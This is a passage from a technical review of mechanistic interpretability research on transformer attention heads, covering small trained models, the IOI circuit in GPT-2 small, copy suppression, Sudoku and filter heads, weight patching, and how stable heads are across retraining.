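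This example also reproduces the result of the embedding intervention. If both names have the same embedding, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1 to 3, which gives attention of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the head attends mainly to position 3. A preference for the third position and unequal preferences among names therefore together explain both of Adhikari's observations, even if the head does not detect the repeated name.

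The second head must give some names more weight than others, because with equal weights its average attention to positions 1 and 2 could not depend on which name repeats. So the trained head does respond to names as well as positions, as Adhikari says, but through these unequal weights rather than by detecting which name occurs twice.

### Training without position vectors

Adhikari also retrained the two-head model without position vectors. Both heads of the retrained model attend mainly to the right name on average, and the model gives that name a probability of about 67%. Adhikari infers that the model can use relationships between the names instead, and that positions make the task easier to learn.

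Without positions, "John Mary John" and "Mary John John" give the end marker the same input, which contains only how often each name occurs. These counts are enough to identify the right name, but a model that treated all names alike could not use them. Every head would give the repeated name twice the weight of the right one, so the heads' combined output would favour either the repeated name or the absent ones. An accuracy of 70% therefore means that the model treats names unequally.

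Because of this inequality, the average attention pattern must favour the right name. Let $p$ and $q$ be the softmax weights of two names and $r$ the combined weight of the markers. Averaged over the two cases in which one name or the other repeats, the attention on the right name minus the attention on a single mention of the repeated name is

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{2\,(r+p+2q)(r+2p+q)}$$

This can't be negative, and is zero only if the two names have equal weights. Any one-layer head without positions will therefore appear to focus on the right name in such an average, even if the model has learned nothing useful. The 70% accuracy, unlike the attention patterns, is evidence of partial learning.

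### What one attention layer can compute

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as a combination of a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one, and several *skip-trigram* models. A skip-trigram has the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B together change the logit of the next token C. Adhikari describes the task as beyond bigram and skip-trigram models, and builds on an earlier argument that one-layer models are not limited to these patterns.

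That argument relies on competition for attention. If a head attends more to one token, it must attend less to the others, so an earlier token's contribution can depend on which other tokens are present. In a sum of skip-trigrams, each earlier token contributes the same amount whichever other tokens are present.

The standard example is two-bit parity, in which the model reads two bits and must output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Knowing only one of the bits doesn't help, so skip-trigrams fail. Two heads can solve it by using competition:

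- The first head attends to the first bit if that bit is 1 and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second bit and copies it.
- The second head attends to the first bit if that bit is 0 and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second bit and writes the opposite value.

One head is not enough for parity, whatever its size. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, prove that $k$ heads in one layer can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$. For one head, the proof is short. The difference between the two output logits is a fraction whose denominator, from the softmax, is always positive. Its sign is therefore the sign of the numerator, which is a plain sum over tokens:

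$$F(x_1,x_2)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\text{constant}$$

Any such sum satisfies $F(0,0)+F(1,1)=F(0,1)+F(1,0)$. Parity requires the two terms on the right to be positive and the two on the left to be zero or negative, so the two sides can't be equal.

With $k$ heads, multiplying by all $k$ denominators gives a sum of products with $k$ factors each, where each factor depends on at most one bit. Every product therefore leaves out at least one of $k+1$ bits, so it cancels when we subtract its total over odd-parity inputs from its total over even-parity inputs. The proof holds for any embedding width and numerical precision, so increasing either can't make up for a missing head.

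Other tasks separate one head from two. *Two (narrow) heads are better than (an arbitrarily wide) one* proves this for selecting endpoints in a directed graph with a cycle. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) compares one and two heads on finding a minimum and a maximum at the same time. It also describes a construction by Viswanathan in which one head acts as an AND gate and the other as an OR gate.

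Adhikari's task is easier than any of these. In the hand-built solution, the attention pattern is the same for every sequence, so a name at position 1 or 2 always adds 10 to its own logit and a name at position 3 always subtracts 10 from it. These effects are skip-trigrams that also depend on position. The task can be solved without competition for attention or duplicate detection because the fixed template always puts the repeated name in the same place.

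The template also limits the comparison with GPT-2 small, whose known circuit for the task has 26 heads. Adhikari argues that pretrained models may have needlessly complex circuits because they learn many tasks at once. This may be true, but a name can be repeated anywhere in ordinary text, so a model can't find the repeated name by position alone.

Tasks in which the relevant position varies can be much harder for a one-layer transformer. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. One could train small models on IOI sentences with varying name positions to separate the effect of the template from that of learning many tasks.

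### No held-out sequences

Adhikari measured the 100% accuracy on the same 60 sequences used for training. The two-head model has more than 400 weights, so it could in principle treat some name pairs as special cases. The second head's attention already suggests that it does not treat all names alike. Testing the model on a few name pairs left out of training would show whether it has learned a general rule.

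Adhikari analyses one trained model of each kind, and another random starting point might lead to a different solution. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that whether small two-layer models that sort numbers use their second layer depends on the random seed. The use of heads was more consistent. In one-layer models with two heads, removing one head made all 20 models lose most of their accuracy, although one head would have been large enough for the task. Other runs of the IOI model would therefore plausibly use both heads too, but they might divide the work differently.

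### Two layers with one head each

Adhikari's last model has two layers, each with one head of size 8. The two heads could solve the task without composition by acting like those of the one-layer model, but training produced a different solution.

In the first layer, the end marker again attends to both of the first two names. The third name also attends to earlier positions, and more to the correct name than to its own earlier mention. Here the switch between positions 1 and 2 doesn't have to come from averaging, because the query comes from the repeated name. A QK matrix that gives low scores to identical names makes "Mary" attend to "John" in "John Mary Mary", and "John" attend to "Mary" in "John Mary John".

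The third name's position then contains information about the right name, which the second layer can read. In the simplest version, the second head attends to position 3 and copies what the first head wrote there, which requires only V-composition. Adhikari tested which kinds of composition the trained model uses by removing the first head's output from the second head's queries, keys or values, one at a time.

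| Composition removed | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries | About 100% |
| Values | About 93% |
| Keys | About 27% |

The abstract of the first version Adhikari posted attributes the model's performance to query–value interactions, but the version published in July 2026 attributes it primarily to query–key interactions. The measurements fit the first description better, because removing the values lowers performance more than three times as much as removing the keys.

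The two ablations that reduce accuracy the most leave it at about 0% and 7%. A model that could still identify the two candidate names, but not which one repeats, would be right about half the time. A model that had lost all information about the names would be right one time in six. Both ablated models do worse than this, so their errors are systematic, which suggests that the ablation also gives the second head a misleading input.

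*Optimal ablation for interpretability* illustrates the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Deleting only that component's information should make the classifier give each answer a probability of 50%, while replacing the component's output with its output from the other input makes the classifier certain of the wrong answer. In the two-layer model, the second head always had the first head's output during training, so after the ablation its queries may make it attend to positions it normally wouldn't.

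Accuracy alone doesn't measure how strong this disruption is. If the ablated model gave the repeated name a probability of 51% and the right name 49% in every sequence, its accuracy would be 0%, even though the two names would be almost equally likely. The logit difference would distinguish this case from a confident error. Mean ablation over all 60 sequences would probably disrupt the second head less.

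## Finding the responsible heads in pretrained models

In a pretrained model, unlike in Adhikari's one-layer models, a head's output can pass through many later heads and MLP layers before it affects the prediction. Researchers therefore have to separate the heads that write the answer from those that act through other heads.

### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small with *path patching*, a form of activation patching that tests one route from a sending head to a receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream, or the queries, keys or values of later heads. For each IOI prompt they made an altered version with three unrelated names, then did the following:

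1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with all heads frozen at their original outputs, except the sender, which gets its output from the altered prompt. Recompute the MLP layers and record what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it react.

The change in the logit difference measures how much the route matters. If the receiver is the final stream, the result resembles direct logit attribution but also includes the response of later MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference on the original prompt and nothing on the altered one, and a later MLP layer responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.5. Direct attribution assigns the head 2, while path patching lowers the logit difference by 1.5.

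Patching the path to the final residual stream had a large effect on the logit difference for five heads. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly lowered it, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 greatly raised it. The first three are the name movers, whose attention to the correct name (IO) averages 0.59. Wang and colleagues then projected the five heads' outputs onto the unembedding vectors of the two names, which is direct logit attribution without the layer-norm scale. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). The other two heads, the negative name movers, lowered the logits of the names they attended to.

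An analysis of the weights agrees with path patching and direct attribution on all five heads. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and applied the final layer norm and the unembedding. They then counted how often the name was among the top five tokens. They call this rate a copy score, but it involves no eigenvalues. It was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, it was 98% for the negative name movers and 12% for an average head.

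Direct attribution misses the rest of the circuit's core because those heads act through the name movers. Path patching to the name movers' queries identified four inhibition heads. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first mention of the repeated name (S1). Tracing further back through the inhibition heads' values and keys, and then through the induction heads' keys, identified the earlier heads.

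| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about S1 to the next token |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second mention (S2) to S1 |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from S2 to the token after S1 |
| Inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Attend from the last token to S2 and steer the name movers away from S1 |
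| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Copy the correct name to the output |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the correct name's logit |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only after they removed all three name movers and repeated the path patching. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by just 5%. They checked how the duplicate-token and induction heads behaved on random repeated tokens but did not analyse the heads' weights. Merullo and colleagues' work on singular directions later provided weight-based evidence for several of these links.

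### Separating the name from its position

In the original prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the inhibition heads could steer the name movers by passing on the repeated name ("avoid John") or its place in the sentence ("avoid the name that came first"). Wang and colleagues separated these signals by changing the prompts.

- Replacing both names with new ones keeps the position of the repeated name but makes the name itself uninformative.
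- Swapping the first two names, to "When Mary and John … John gave", keeps the repeated name but reverses its position.
- Changing only the last name, to "When John and Mary … Mary gave", reverses both.

They copied the inhibition heads' outputs from each kind of changed prompt into the original and measured the logit difference. Combining the changes gave all six cases:

| Name signal | Original position | Reversed position |
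|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum describes these results well. Let $p$ be 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and let $t$ be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name. Then

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,p+0.99\,t$$

with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The head outputs alone would not have revealed this, because on ordinary IOI prompts the two signals always agree.

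Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that the position signal encodes whether the repeated name had earlier appeared before or after the word "and". Wang and colleagues had expected it to encode mainly the distance between S1 and S2. The 2024 paper used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Three of the directions the autoencoder found in layer 5 clearly affected the logit difference, and all three seemed to encode the name's position relative to "and".

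They tested this without the autoencoder by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2. When the replacements came from prompts with different names and extra text at the start and between S1 and S2, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its logit difference relative to zero ablation. When the replacement prompts differed from the originals only in having "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43%. The signal therefore depends heavily on "and", although the remaining 43% means other information may also contribute.

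### How far the circuit explains the behaviour

The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside its 26 heads. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. The two stayed close when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the subsets that produced the largest gap, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit leaves out components that can matter.

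In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found a different problem by repeating the correct name in the prompt. For example, they inserted "Mary was happy" after the first clause of the sentence about John and Mary. Wang and colleagues had summarised the circuit as an algorithm that finds the names, removes any that repeat and outputs the one that remains. Both names repeat in these prompts, so the algorithm should remove both and fail.

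| Mentions of the correct name | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the model it is meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which mean-ablates every path outside the circuit. This leaves S2 as the only token that can send information through the duplicate-token and induction heads, so the inhibition heads receive information only about the wrong name and always suppress it. In the full model, the inhibition head L8H6 splits its attention between S2 and the second mention of the correct name.

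New circuit searches on the changed prompts found the same heads, with some extra connections from the input. The connections overlapped with those in the original circuit by 92% for prompts with two mentions and 85% for prompts with three. The list of heads carried over to new prompts better than the explanation of what the heads compute.

The measured quality of a circuit also depends on the kind of ablation. The IOI circuit is defined by connections between components, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole components. The paper finds that such choices strongly affect the score. A circuit's size also depends on the chosen faithfulness target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, in a standard model with 144 heads, the same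 number as GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit needed 4,000 of 32,491 connections to reach 90% faithfulness and 16,000 to reach 95%.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) question whether a task has only one circuit. They trained masks to find small sets of connections in GPT-2 that can do the task with everything else set to zero, and penalised each new set for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both reached 100% accuracy on IOI and shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many.

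Their own figures limit that conclusion. Removing the first set leaves 93% of the second set and the rest of the network in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second set works only when the rest of the network is zeroed. Setting about 96% of all connections to zero also takes the model far from its normal operation, so the masks may isolate ways of doing the task that the intact model doesn't use.

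### L10H7: a head that suppresses copying

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit, hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, L10H7, on ordinary text and found a more general function, which they call *copy suppression*. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On IOI sentences, the name movers in layer 9 predict the correct name, so L10H7 suppresses that name too.

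The first evidence came from L10H7's effect on the output. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head helps most, which account for half of its benefit to the loss. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a token that appeared in the context, and the head attended strongly to that token and suppressed it more than almost any other, ranking it among its ten most suppressed. Most of the head's effect on the loss came through the direct path to the logits, so direct attribution is suitable here.

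The weights explain both parts of this behaviour. The OV matrix suppresses the attended token, as the top-$k$ test in the section on copying showed. The QK test used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent the model predicting that token, and effective embeddings as the keys. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the token's own. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might just match identical tokens, but the match was much weaker when effective embeddings were used as both queries and keys.

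To measure how much of the head this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept each attended token's contribution only where it lowered that token's own logit, and only for the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be the resulting change in the model's predictions (measured as KL divergence) and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ the change when the head's direct effect is mean-ablated. Then

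$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it reads gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained part is in what the head writes. Attribution, weights and ablation agree on the head's main function, and ablation also measures how much is left unexplained.

Copy suppression also accounts for some self-repair on IOI. Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how the direct effects of all later heads changed, and these two accounted for 39% of the total change. This figure excludes MLP layers and layer normalisation. Backup heads supplied much of the rest by a different mechanism. Removing the correct name's unembedding direction from their input made little difference to most of them,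 so they must respond to something else that the name movers write.

The same weight test picked out two of GPT-2 medium's three most negative heads on IOI. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

### Heads that enforce the rules of Sudoku

The rules of Sudoku determine exactly which tokens a head should suppress, whereas in most text this can't be specified exactly. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer with eight layers and eight heads per layer on written-out Sudoku solutions, in which each token places one digit in one cell. The model completes 97.5% of new puzzles correctly.

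Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one box or to a band of rows or columns. Direct logit attribution showed that a head covering a column lowers a digit's logit for every cell there if the digit is already in the column, and raises it if the digit is missing. Kniazev and Fijalkow then mean-ablated three such heads and measured the logits of illegal placements in each head's own region and in a comparison region of the same type.

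| Head | Region | Change in its region | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Ablation confirms the suppression and shows that later layers don't fully make up for its loss. The test covered only illegal placements, so only attribution supports the claim that these heads also promote missing digits.

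The choice of direction can hide a component's effect. In the last MLP layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has a single possible digit left. Each neuron raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell almost equally, so its contribution to the logit difference between the right digit and another digit in that cell would be near zero. Yet ablating the neurons for a cell lowered the probability of the right placement by 0.59, because the model then favoured a placement in another cell. Comparing placements in two different cells would reveal this effect.

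Attribution based on the neurons' output weights gives an effect of +3.0 on each logit, while ablation removes 11.4. The 3.0 is probably the effect per unit of activation, so an activation of about 4 would explain the difference.

### Filter heads in a 70-billion-parameter model

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied a far larger model, the 80-layer Llama-70B. They asked it to pick an item from a list, such as the only fruit. Some heads in the middle layers attend from the last token to the item that fits. To test whether these heads' queries contain the condition "is a fruit", they saved a head's query from the fruit prompt and inserted it into a prompt with a different list and question, such as "find the vehicle". The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list.

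Patching a single head often failed to change the answer, because other heads counteracted the change. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a mask to select a set of heads and patched them all at once. Patching 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, made the model choose the item that fitted the inserted condition in 86.3% of cases. The same heads worked for professions (83.6%), less well for nationalities (50.4%), and hardly at all for rhymes (4.1%), so they select by meaning rather than sound.

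When the last token could attend only to the start of the text in these 79 heads, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%, which supports their role. The same restriction on random heads left accuracy at 99.6%. On counting tasks, ablating the heads found for counting left accuracy at 89.8%, so the model must count largely by other means.

An analysis of key weights supports the intervention results. Sharma and colleagues multiplied an item's residual stream by one filter head's key matrix and took the dot product with saved queries for 16 categories. The highest score identified the item's category well without any training. They did not study the heads' OV matrices or direct attributions, so the evidence is more about where these heads read than what they write.

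This result depends on whether the question comes before or after the list. When the question came first, patching the queries had almost no effect. With this order, the model can check each item against the question while processing the list and store the outcome at that item's position. To test this, Sharma and colleagues replaced one item's internal states with those it would have had after a question it satisfied. The model then tended to choose that item, whatever the prompt asked. Heads identified using one order would therefore be the wrong ones for the other.

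### Weight patching: where training stored the behaviour

A head can pass on a signal without its own weights having changed to produce it. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters to versions trained to follow instructions. They copied one component's weights from the trained version into the base model and kept the input the same.

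As a measure, they used the average change that an instruction, such as "answer in capital letters", makes to the residual stream of the trained model. Let $F$ be the cosine similarity between the current stream and this direction. The effect of component $c$ is

$$E(c)=\frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s trained weights})-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained})-F(\text{base})}$$

If $F$ is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the trained one and 0.3 after the swap, the effect is 0.25.

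Activation patching mainly identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly identified MLP neurons in early layers. Ablating the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons produce the signal and the heads collect and route it. In the 3-billion-parameter model, they also traced which neurons feed the 20 most important heads. On average, weight patching had also found 35% of these neurons.

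The comparison is somewhat biased against heads because a head's score leaves out any changes training made to the key and value matrices. Sun and colleagues swapped only a head's query and output matrices, since several heads in these models can share key and value matrices.

### What changes in larger models

In Llama-3-8B, the 32 heads of a layer share eight sets of key and value matrices, four heads to a set. This is called *grouped-query attention*, and GPT-2 doesn't have it. Direct attribution still works head by head, because every head has its own attention pattern and output matrix, but patching a key or value changes four heads at once. Because the heads in a group share a value matrix, their OV matrices also read from the same directions of the residual stream, so this overlap isn't evidence that the heads have similar functions.

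MLP layers matter in small models too, but a circuit made only of heads may not show this. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could remove any one MLP layer except the first and the model still did well on IOI, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all the later MLP layers together. Path patching counts an MLP layer's response as part of the route between two heads, so it never identifies the layer itself. Weight patching suggests that, for instruction following, leaving out the MLP layers would miss the source of the behaviour.

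A head may also have several functions. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten autoencoder directions most closely tied to each head of GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, so about 90% of heads probably do at least two different things. L10H2, for example, both copies digits from earlier in the text and helps complete web addresses. On both tasks, ablating it raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer. It is also a backup name mover, which is the only one of these functions that an attribution on IOI sentences would find.

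Heads that look redundant may behave differently. L5H1 and L5H5 are both induction heads, but L5H1 mostly needs at least two matching tokens before the one it predicts. When Kissane and colleagues shortened the match to one token, L5H1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43.

Results can change with even a modest increase in model size. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads with large direct effects on IOI, but not all of them attended to the two names. Researchers have analysed the weights of much larger models, including a 235-billion-parameter model studied by Feng and Li, but these analyses don't attribute any behaviour to a head.

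### Stability across prompts and training runs

The set of responsible heads can depend on how a prompt arranges its content. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected heads separately for four arrangements, three fixed and one random. It selected a single head for one arrangement and twelve for another, and the two sets shared no heads. For each fixed arrangement, the selection was identical across five random seeds. For the random arrangement, the overlap between the sets for three seeds ranged from 5 of 9 heads to 6 of 7. Repeating an analysis with new seeds therefore doesn't test whether its result holds for other prompts.

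Similar tasks can also use different heads. Sun and colleagues found little overlap among the most important heads for six kinds of instruction, even though heads played the same routing role in each.

A retrained model may not have the same heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained models of 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers, each from 5 or 50 random starting points. For each head in one model, they looked for the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of every other model. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

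In deeper layers, the heads that varied most between runs also tended to be more important than others in their layer. Training with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights, made heads considerably more stable. The residual stream varied much less than the heads, so retrained models may hold similar information but divide the computation among their heads differently. Bali and colleagues compared only attention patterns, but two heads with similar patterns can still write different vectors to the residual stream.
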